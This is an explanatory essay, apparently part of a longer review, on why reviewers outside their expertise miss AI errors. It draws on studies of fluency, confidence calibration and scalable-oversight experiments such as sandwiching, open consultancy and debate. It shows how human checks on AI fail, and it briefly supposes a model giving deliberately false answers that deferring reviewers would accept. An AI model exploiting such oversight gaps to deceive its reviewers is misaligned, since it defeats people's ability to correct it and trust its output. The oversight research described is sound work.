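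Suppose a reader thinks an explanation is 60% likely to be right. She believes, from reading human authors, that 90% of correct explanations read smoothly and only 30% of wrong ones do. By Bayes' rule, a smooth explanation should raise her confidence to 82%. But if an AI's correct and wrong answers read equally smoothly, her confidence should stay at 60%. If she judges the AI's explanation as she would a human author's, her confidence will be 22 percentage points too high.

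In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi calls mistaking plausible language for truth "epistemia". He also argues that a model can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy with earlier text. Even if he is right, the analogy can be informative, since the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did.

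In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone directly. They gave AI models hidden instructions to answer with either authority or caution and, in other runs, to use either technical language or words suited to a child. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they saw in each answer. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers marked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

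The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and the undercount was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in the models' ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

Technical language did not have this effect. The crowdworkers' counts of factual errors hardly changed with the complexity of the wording, and the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex answers, so a reader would have been right to trust those answers a little more. Ratings of overall quality correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), though readers may also judge an answer to be assertive because it is good.

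In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors and contradictions in these answers, even though an irrelevant answer isn't necessarily false or self-contradictory. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and then judge the details to match. The same habit would lead people to judge the details of a polished answer more favorably.

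These models date from 2023, and the people who marked the reference sample knew what result they were hoping for. The experiment is good evidence that an assertive tone hides errors from ordinary readers. But it didn't compare readers who knew a subject with readers who didn't, so it doesn't show whether tone matters more when readers know less about the subject.

Collins and colleagues provide a newer example with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They compared its ordinary answers to physics questions with answers it drew from fringe papers, and two physicists marked both sets out of ten for correctness. The ordinary answers scored between 6 and 10, and the fringe answers scored at most 2. Some of the questions concerned the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but cannot yet derive from theory. When asked whether a deeper law explains it, the model drew on the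 fringe papers to answer yes and list ten explanations, from the packing of spheres to knots in spacetime. Most came with an author and a date, and the answer ended with a confident conclusion. An outsider could take ten unrelated derivations of one number as independent confirmation of a deeper law, whereas a physicist would probably see them as a sign of numerology.

The non-physicists on the team said they could not have told the two sets of answers apart without help. The team did not test any other lay readers, so this shows that a very wrong answer can be fluent and detailed, but not how many people would believe it.

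An answer can also seem complete just because it is long and covers many points. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers who ran that study attributed the preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence. A reader who doesn't know the subject will struggle to see what such an answer leaves out, as the non-physicians did with the radiology reports.

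### Dr. Fox and the gurus

In the best-known experiment on style without substance, described in *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor to play an expert called Dr. Fox and give a nonsensical lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a blog post about the surviving film, reports that 55 professionals in three audiences, mostly educators, asked him questions and gave him good ratings.

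People often cite the Doctor Fox study as proof that a good performance can make an audience think it has learned something. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students, and each group rated it highly. But when asked, the students did not think they had learned anything. Their ratings reflected their enjoyment of the lecture.

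This matters because the knowledge boundary illusion is a claim about belief, and a reviewer who gives a pleasant answer four stars may not think it is true. But the lecture had no content to believe, whereas a typical AI error is a definite statement, such as a risk of 1%, that a reader can think she has learned.

In a later experiment, whose abstract Discover magazine reprinted, 207 students watched lectures that varied in content and delivery. Students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more when the delivery was dull, but their ratings no longer reflected the amount of content when it was highly engaging. They also scored better on a test after the engaging lectures, so lively delivery helped them even though it made their ratings less informative.

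Obscurity can impress people as well. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) observes that readers of certain intellectuals often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He explains this through the psychology of trust and authority, and argues that admiration can build on itself as it spreads through a population. It might start with a reader who thinks highly of the writer and poorly of her own understanding. Under the Bayesian formula, she should blame herself when a passage makes no sense.

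But most of the AI errors described so far, such as the wrong definition of a diffractive optic and the 1% figure, are easy to follow. A guru's reader at least knows that she hasn't understood, whereas the physician understands every word of the answer about chromosome 21, so she may feel that she has checked it.

### How physicists dismiss a fringe paper

Specialists also rely on signs of quality that have little to do with checking the content, but they have better signs to go on. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, the sociologist Harry Collins describes a published paper he received in late 2010. Its author, a university physicist he calls John Clapham, argued that the world's main gravitational-wave detectors could never work because the light inside them travels through a vacuum. Collins was not a physicist but had studied the field since 1972, and as far as he could judge, the paper had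 all the marks of serious work. A physicist in the field agreed that it was "professionally done".

Collins sent the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave scientists and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied, and none of them planned to study it further. Only one said he could dismiss it on purely technical grounds. The others mostly relied on what they knew about papers of this kind. Several noticed that it mainly cited its author and a small circle of obscure journals. Some recognised it as an attack on relativity, a type of argument that physicists had examined at length and stopped taking seriously years before.

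Eight of the ten had never heard of the journal, and nine had never heard of the author. This counted against the paper because they knew which journals and authors a specialist should know. Collins had not heard of them either, but could not conclude anything from that. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and found "no obvious red flags".

The scientists knew that this way of judging could fail, and one mentioned the risk of missing an "unknown Einstein". They were right in this case, since LIGO, one of the detectors Clapham had dismissed, recorded its first gravitational wave in 2015. But most of them reached the right verdict without working through his argument, using knowledge they had absorbed from years of contact with colleagues.

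Collins and Thorne argue that AI models lack this knowledge too, because they don't take part in those conversations. They accept that a model might reach similar judgements from the written record, where fringe claims are rare. GPT-5.1's ordinary answers broadly matched the physicists' own, which suggests that it often reaches similar judgements on well-established questions.

Collins listed eight cues that led the specialists to reject the paper. Five of them concern its author, its journal or its citations. If an AI system repeated Clapham's argument in its own words without naming the source, a specialist would lose those five cues and have to rely more on the physics. An outsider would see only a well-written explanation of why the detectors cannot work.

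## Whether reviewers' confidence falls along with their ability to check

An outsider may doubt an explanation even if they can find nothing wrong with it. Suppose the physician has just read that her patient's risk is 1%, and a colleague asks how likely the answer is to be right. She might say 85%, because the AI is usually right. The colleague asks whether she could have worked out the risk herself, and she says no. Asked whether she could tell if the figure were wrong, she thinks about it and says probably not.

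A reviewer may be confident in the AI's answer, in her own knowledge or in her ability to check the answer. Her confidence can be high in one and low in another without contradiction, so a claim that it "stays up" outside her field could be about any of the three. Researchers have measured different ones, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between their results.

### Confidence in the AI's answer

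Steyvers and colleagues measured the first kind. Their 301 participants each read an AI's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When the AI gave its ordinary explanations, these estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones (the AUC of about 0.6 mentioned earlier). On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the AI was right.

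Participants gave the AI's answers high ratings even though they were aware that they didn't know the material. At the end, they estimated how well they would do on similar multiple-choice questions. The median estimate ranged from 30% in subjects such as high school physics to 45% in subjects such as high school world history, while guessing among four options would score 25%.

People who felt more knowledgeable judged the answers about as well as those who felt less knowledgeable. For each topic, Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who expected to score above 50% with those who expected less. For answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the AUC was 0.600 in the first group and 0.579 in the second, and their calibration errors were almost identical. The groups were based on people's own estimates of their knowledge, so specialists might have done better.

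In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that the researchers had altered to begin with words such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. GPT-3.5's long ones had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the AI was. Participants' confidence fell sharply when the AI expressed doubt. Across the models, confidence also rose with length, but participants' AUC barely differed between the long explanations (0.54) and the briefest (0.57).

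The researchers had assigned the expressions of doubt without regard to how sure the model was. To estimate the effect of matching them to the model's confidence, they reanalyzed only the ratings where the two agreed, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer to which the model gave a low internal probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the AI's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since nobody took part in an experiment with matched wording. Participants' own answers were no more accurate in this subset, because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell anyone what the right one is. A reviewer who can send doubtful answers to a specialist would still benefit from the warning.

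The size of the overconfidence depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They selected questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Questions on which a model had very low confidence were rare in the original multiple-choice set, so a participant who expected the AI's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident here. The selection is a weaker explanation for the low AUC, since it gave participants plenty of errors to find.

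The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long superseded. Current models would get many more of these questions right, but that doesn't necessarily mean people are any better at spotting the errors that remain. The more recent experiments mostly measure other kinds of confidence.

### Confidence in an answer produced with AI

Someone who submits an answer they reached with an AI's help has to judge a mixture of the AI's work and their own. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, which require no knowledge of law. Participants had to send ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least one message about each problem and could send as many more as they liked. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong advice came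 from GPT-4o's own mistakes.

The 246 participants in the first study solved 13.0 problems on average and believed they had solved 16.5. They rated their confidence in each answer on a 100-step slider, averaging 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The AUC, which measures how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found with different questions and models. For 36 participants, confidence did not distinguish them at all.

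Most of the overestimate may have come from participants overrating ChatGPT rather than themselves. They thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. Working through the problems with it did not lower their estimate, which had been 16.5 before they started. About 59% described using it in ways the researchers classed as highly trusting, such as copying in the question and taking the answer, and people who work like that are unlikely to find out how often it is wrong.

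The second study, with 452 people, added a group who worked without AI. It also offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment, in case participants in the first study hadn't tried to be accurate.

| Group | Problems solved (of 20) | Participants' own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In this comparison, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people using ChatGPT, although the Finnish research institute HIIT announced the work under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. ChatGPT raised both the scores and the estimates by about three and a half problems. The result still counts against the hope that people would be warier of answers a machine had helped produce.

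In the first study, people who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI, measured separately

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. Participants received advice from GPT-4, but the researchers had secretly deleted important steps from it. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information from 1 to 7.

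In the first of two studies, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's advice. The less confident they were in their own planning, the more often they asked for the advice and the more closely they followed it. This makes sense if the AI is good, but it means that someone who correctly senses her own limits may doubt the AI less and rely on it more.

In the second study, the researchers deleted three steps from each piece of advice and randomly chose which of 300 people would see it. People who saw the advice included 18% of the deleted steps in their plans, compared with 25% for those who didn't. Yet seeing the advice raised confidence in the AI. The researchers detected no connection between how much people trusted the AI beforehand and whether they filled in the missing steps.

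People had some reason to feel more confident with the advice, since it listed many sensible steps and did help. Plans written with it contained 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% without it, though GPT-4 also did the scoring, which adds some uncertainty. Most people missed the deleted steps even when planning alone, and the advice made this somewhat more common.

Colombatto and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that advice boosts people's confidence in themselves. The two groups did not differ in self-confidence overall, and the paper bases its conclusion on a weaker link between the ratings before and after the task among people who saw advice (p = 0.042). When everyone later planned another event without help, those who had seen advice were no more confident than the others. Self-confidence was also still somewhat informative, since people who felt surer of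 their own planning included more of the deleted steps, and seeing the advice did not measurably change this.

In other settings, confidence may spread from the AI to the user. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. The review also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking when using it, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. So high self-confidence isn't always the problem, and some self-confidence may make a reviewer more willing to object.

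### Judging knowledge with the knowledge that is missing

One psychological explanation for misplaced confidence is that people use their knowledge of a subject to judge how much of it they know. To realise that she can't check the 1% figure, the physician has to know roughly what a check would involve. If she doesn't, she may not notice the gap in her knowledge. She may correctly think that she has read the answer carefully and found no problem.

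Kruger and Dunning made this argument famous in 1999. They tested people on logical reasoning, grammar and humour. In Koch's summary, they argued that people need the same skills to perform well and to recognise good performance. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) recounts that the lowest-scoring quarter thought they had done better than 62% of people, which was about 50 percentile points too high.

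There is a statistical objection to this result. Suppose nobody knows how well they did, and everyone guesses the 62nd percentile because most people think they are a bit above average. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 50 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by 26. This reproduces the observed pattern even though the skilled have no more insight than the unskilled. Luck adds to the effect, since some people land in the bottom quarter only because they did worse than usual, and their higher estimates of themselves were partly right.

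The objection doesn't show that unskilled people judge themselves well. It shows that this way of dividing people up can't establish that they judge themselves worse than anyone else. Fernandes and colleagues tried to get around the problem with a statistical model. If someone's true share of correct answers is Φ(θ), where θ is their skill and Φ is the bell-curve function from the model of the reviewer, the share they expect is

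Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here b is a bias that everyone in the group shares, and σ is the noise in their self-knowledge. When σ is 1, everyone's estimate shifts by the same amount on the model's scale. When σ is larger, estimates bunch towards the middle, which produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which weak performers overestimate themselves most and strong ones may underestimate themselves.

For the 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study, the model's estimates were b = 0.23 and σ = 1.78. For the 246 people who used ChatGPT, they were b = 0.45 and σ = 1.01. With these values, the formula gives the following results.

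| True share correct | Expected share, without AI | Expected share, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 33% | 29% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 84% | 76% | 92% |

The strongest performers in the table underrate themselves without AI, but everyone overrates themselves with ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues therefore conclude that AI use removes the Dunning–Kruger effect. Koch's explanation is that people normally judge themselves partly by their output, and AI makes everyone's output look good regardless of how much they understand.

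That may be right, but the evidence for a flat pattern is not very strong. Using ChatGPT narrowed the spread of scores. Nearly half of the participants solved exactly 14 or 15 problems, which leaves few differences in skill for a statistical model to analyze. In the raw figures, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated its score the most, by 4.5 problems, compared with 1.7 for the highest-scoring group. So the Neuroscience News headline *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* goes too far. The lowest scorers were still less confident than the highest, expecting 15.3 correct answers compared with 17.7, whereas popular accounts of the Dunning-Kruger effect often suggest that the lowest scorers are the most confident.

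In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of which were invented, such as "annualized credit". People who rated their knowledge of finance higher claimed to know more about the invented terms. In another experiment, the researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable. They then claimed more familiarity with places that don't exist.

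People seem to judge whether they know a particular thing partly by how much they think they know about the subject. If reviewers do the same, they may be most at risk of missing errors just outside their own field. A physician reading about chromosomes might mistake a plausible but invented genetic term for something she once learned, because she has a general sense of competence that a lawyer reading the same text would lack. However, none of the participants in these experiments were checking an AI's work, so the experiments didn't test this prediction about reviewers.

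### Signs that people notice their limits

Reviewers sometimes recognise that they do not know enough to check the work. The ontology editors who could not tell AI-written definitions from human ones were also the ones who reported little confidence in their scores.

For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university in three waves over about six months, with between 21 and 36 participants in each. Each wave included four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. Participants who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought the solution was correct and, separately, whether they thought they could prove it.

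Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest, but belief in the answers fell much less. On the hardest problem, belief was 35 percentage points above accuracy, which implies that about 82% of people thought their solution was right. Confidence in proving it was 14 points lower than belief, at a little under 70%, but still some 20 points above accuracy. So some people believed an answer while admitting that they couldn't show it was correct.

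These numbers are weak evidence. The study had no comparison group and ran no significance tests. The questions about belief and proof went only to people who had used ChatGPT, so a percentage may be based on only a dozen or so answers. The accuracy figure may also include people who worked without ChatGPT. The study is still useful because it paired questions about belief and proof, which larger experiments seldom do.

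A much larger experiment found no clear sign that using AI damages self-knowledge. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic and then take a six-problem test without help. One group practised alone. The other four could use an AI assistant, and some of those groups also received feedback on their AI use or points for doing more of the work themselves. Participants rated their confidence in each test answer. The average AUC was 0.75 for people who had practised alone and 0.70 for those who had the AI without feedback or points. The differences across the five groups could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.66).

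The test was not very sensitive, though. The comparison leaves out the 303 people who got all six problems right or all six wrong, because an AUC can't be calculated without at least one right and one wrong answer. Each remaining person's AUC is based on six answers. Given the spread in the two groups, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a drop of 0.14 to a gain of 0.04. The experiment gives no evidence of harm, but it could have missed a moderate amount.

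The study's task also differed from a reviewer's. Participants judged their own unaided answers to problems of a kind they had just practised, and they had seen the correct solution after each practice problem. That feedback may be why they underestimated their test scores on average, whereas participants in Fernandes and colleagues' studies overestimated theirs. A reviewer working outside her field rarely gets such feedback.

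Maier and colleagues also asked people beforehand how confident they were that they could solve the problems without AI. Those who felt more confident did considerably better on the test, so people had a fair idea of how good they were at fractions. The less confident also asked the assistant for complete answers more often. Like the event planners, they seem to have recognised a weakness and so handed more of the work to the AI.

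### What "constant confidence" can mean

A sensible reviewer should be as confident, on average, in the AI's answers outside her own subject as in those within it, if the AI is equally accurate in both.

A hypothetical reviewer knows that an AI is right 90% of the time. On a familiar subject, she checks its answers and objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, she objects to 80 wrong and 45 right ones, so an answer she objects to has a 36% chance of being right, and one she accepts has a 98% chance. On an unfamiliar subject, she can't check anything, so she gives every answer a 90% chance of being right.

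| Her average confidence in | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 90% | 90% |
| Right answers | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 48% | 90% |

She is perfectly calibrated in both columns. When she loses the ability to check, her average confidence stays the same, but her confidence in wrong answers nearly doubles. She has made no mistake in reasoning, but she can't tell which answers deserve less than 90% confidence. Someone who looked only at the errors would see her grow more confident as she knew less, and might mistakenly call it an illusion.

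The radiology residents who read AI estimates of cancer risk showed a similar pattern. Those early in their training had less confidence than advanced residents in good estimates and more confidence in bad ones. People using ChatGPT on logic problems had confidence scores of 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, close to those in the last column of the table, though they also overestimated how many answers were right.

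Reviewers who stay equally confident on an unfamiliar subject are making an error if the AI is less accurate there. In the earlier example, the AI is right 60% of the time on rare illnesses, so the physician would be overconfident by 30 percentage points if she were still 90% confident in its answers. To test whether reviewers make this error, researchers would need to measure the same reviewers' confidence on subjects they know and subjects they don't, and know the AI's accuracy on both. None of the experiments described here did this. Those by Steyvers, Fernandes and their colleagues show that people can overrate an AI, but not that they overrate it more when they know less about the subject.

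Reviewers' confidence that they can check an answer, unlike their confidence that it is right, should fall near the edge of their expertise however accurate the AI is. The limited evidence suggests that it does fall, though perhaps not far enough. A reviewer can therefore be 90% sure of an answer and still know that she couldn't tell if it were wrong.

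## Why looking things up often fails to expose the error

A reviewer who knows she can't judge an answer can look it up. The physician has a search engine, medical journals and some time before her patient's next appointment. If she could reliably find the correct risk, it would hardly matter that she had never learned it.

### Questions that a search doesn't settle

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), released in 2023, is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. Highly skilled non-experts got 34% right, even with unrestricted web access for more than half an hour on average. Guessing would have scored 25%, so their score is about what they would get by finding the answer to one question in eight and guessing the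 rest. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after allowing for mistakes identified in retrospect.

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%, not far above the non-experts. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, scores 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that it no longer measures the best models' ability well.

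Suppose a reviewer who answers 34% of questions correctly after searching checks a model that answers 96% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When their answers differ, the reviewer is right only about 2% of the time.

However, GPQA deliberately uses questions that are hard to answer by searching, so its results don't show how common such questions are in ordinary work. The non-experts also had to find the answer themselves. A reviewer starts with a proposed answer, and checking it could be much easier, just as checking a path through a maze is easier than finding one.

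### Asking the model itself

A reviewer can also question the AI. An experiment at Anthropic made this look promising in 2022 (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). It used a design called **sandwiching**, which Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. The participants are in much the same position as people supervising a system that knows more than they do, except that someone can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

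Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using questions with known answers in place of the experts. One task used exam questions on many subjects from a test called MMLU. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which was too long to read in that time. They could chat with the model as much as they liked but could not search the web.

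| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People who chatted with an unreliable model did better than the model and much better than they had done alone. They described ways of cross-examining it, such as asking for individual facts before the overall answer, or clearing the conversation and asking again to see whether its answer changed. If this questioning was why they did well, people might be able to supervise a model that knew more than they did. Bowman and colleagues called the results "an encouraging sign".

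The researchers also acknowledged weaknesses. Each result rests on four people, because they excluded one participant per task who had scored higher alone than the best model. They showed participants the right answer after every question, which isn't possible for reviewers in real use, although scores barely improved over time. On the exam questions, access to the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, taking them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Some participants accepted confident, plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

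### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts to find out why the participants had done so well. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). They did best on questions where they sent no messages at all. The researchers found the same pattern in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. If cross-examination were why the participants did well, one might expect longer conversations to produce better answers.

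Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. The transcripts don't prove this. People probably talk longer about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so longer discussions would go with more wrong answers even if the talking helped.

But a rough calculation shows that the participants could have reached their score of 75% by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. People alone got 57.2% of the four-option exam questions right, which is the score expected if they knew 42.9% of the answers and guessed the others. The model, when asked plainly, was also right 57.2% of the time. Combining the two gives 0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572, or about 76%. The match is this close partly by luck, since the calculation assumes that people always recognise when they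 know an answer, and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. Still, it can explain the result without assuming that anyone caught the model's mistakes by questioning it.

For the reading task, by contrast, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 77% that participants achieved, and Recchia and colleagues found no link in this task between the length of a conversation and whether the answer was right. Participants could also check an answer by asking the model for a supporting quotation and looking for it in the story. The reading task is therefore better evidence that people can supervise a model, but participants needed the source text in front of them to do so.

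A reviewer who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest adds less as the model improves. Let k be the share of questions she knows, a the model's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the others. The model alone scores ka + (1 − k)b. With the reviewer, the score is k + (1 − k)b, because she corrects every mistake on the questions she knows. She therefore adds k(1 − a), which falls to zero as the model learns what she knows. The table shows this for a reviewer who knows 40% of the answers.

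| Model's accuracy on what she knows (a) | Model's accuracy on the rest (b) | Model alone | With the reviewer | Share of the model's errors she corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 76% | 40% |
| 90% | 75% | 81% | 85% | 21% |
| 100% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 0% |

The reviewer contributes nothing in the last row, even though she and the model together get 94% right, compared with 76% in the first row. Every remaining error is on a question where she copied the model's answer, and she would have copied a deliberately false answer just as readily.

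### A first test with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants would know few of the answers, so the answer-or-defer strategy would be of little use. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that very few people speak. Before receiving help, participants were right 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. They then chatted with GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. The instructions recommended the cross-examination techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful.

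People whose only help was chatting with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by accepting its direct answers. A second group, who also read arguments the model had written for each of the two options, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from 75%.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, looks more closely at the questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and 72 of them (38%) got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the correct answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, participants drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together the right answer from its responses. So cross-examination sometimes works, but participants would have got about half of these questions right by ignoring the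 model and tossing a coin.

The second group did better than the first on the questions the model got wrong. This result was exploratory, but it gives some support to debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

### Twenty minutes of research

These participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well enough on a short version of the task. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. The AI, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, gave the right answer 75% of the time.

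For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In this set-up, which researchers call **open consultancy**, the judge sees the one answer the AI has chosen and its argument for it. Half of the participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to check its answer. Everyone moved the slider again, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools, and then set the slider for the last time.

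People with the suggested research questions put the slider on the correct side for 73% of the questions, and people without them did so for 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. Participants spent roughly 1,700 hours searching in total. They may well have corrected some of GPT-4's errors, but if so, they also rejected at least as many correct answers.

Participants' confidence changed more than their accuracy. On average, they became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after 20 minutes of research. This happened whether the answer was right or wrong, so checking a wrong answer tended to leave people more convinced it was right.

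Research helped participants distinguish right answers from wrong ones a little, but not enough to lower their confidence in the wrong answers. Their confidence rose for both, and research multiplied the odds they gave by about twice as much for right answers as for wrong ones. For example, if a wrong answer moved someone from 50% to 75%, a right one would have moved them to about 86%.

Research also roughly doubled the odds that people gave to the correct option. But GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so people who had only become more confident in whatever it told them would also have moved towards the correct option on average.

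People became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, even when they were offered $15 for each correct answer. The researchers ran the experiment in two waves and offered this payment in the second. In the first wave, people with the suggested research questions did slightly worse than those without (72% compared with 74%), and in the second this difference disappeared.

### How a search comes to support a wrong answer

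An expert who doubts an answer has some idea where it might be wrong and can check there, while an outsider mostly has to search using the answer's own terms. When the physician looks up her patient's condition, she might confirm that people can carry such a rearrangement without knowing it, and that it can cause Down syndrome in their children. She might even find the 1% figure on a page about a different cause of the syndrome and not realize that it doesn't apply. Everything she read would be true, but it wouldn't show her that the answer gives the wrong risk.

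Participants in the main experiment wrote short accounts of their reasoning. Some who had grown more confident in a wrong answer said they had found nothing against it. One worked through all the suggested research questions and wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Another, on a hearsay question, found several exceptions to the rule that seemed to fit GPT-4's answer and "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B".

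Finding nothing against an answer is evidence for it, but how much depends on who is looking. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the reviewer's search has a chance q of turning up something that contradicts it, and if it is right, she never finds a contradiction. When the search finds nothing,

P(answer right) = 0.75 / [0.75 + 0.25(1 − q)]

An expert who would find four errors in five (q = 0.8) can go from 75% to 94% sure that an answer is correct after a search that finds nothing wrong. An outsider who would find one in five (q = 0.2) should only go from 75% to 79%. If the outsider draws the expert's conclusion from the same search result, she will be badly overconfident. To avoid this she needs a rough idea of her own q, which is hard to estimate if nobody tells her about the errors she misses.

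GPT-4's suggestions could have raised q by pointing people to the weak spots in its answers. For each of the 12 questions it got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, the experts chose 39% of all the suggestions and only 55% of those GPT-4 had labelled "high priority". Every question had at least one useful suggestion, but participants had no way of telling which suggestions were useful, and many would have taken a long time to research properly.

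An example in the extended paper shows why the suggestions may not have helped much. Participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differ in a single word. GPT-4 explained that one uses *klaku*, "cry", and the other *krixa*, "scream", and chose the first. Its first four suggestions were to look up *klaku*, look up *krixa*, and check GPT-4's reading of two other phrases, which only tests claims already in the answer. The last two, both marked low priority, were to look for a better way to express the sentence and for nuances the answer had missed. Someone short of time would probably have confirmed the dictionary meanings and stopped there, which would expose a mistranslated word but not a grammar rule that the answer never mentioned.

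As with the omissions in the radiology reports, a person has to know roughly what is missing before they can search for it.

### Is it confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to **confirmation bias**, the tendency to look for, notice and favour information that fits what one already believes. Here the belief is that the AI is probably right. This differs from deference, since a person who defers has no need to search. One participant came closer to deference when, after failing to make sense of a legal question, they felt they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", since the AI was usually right.

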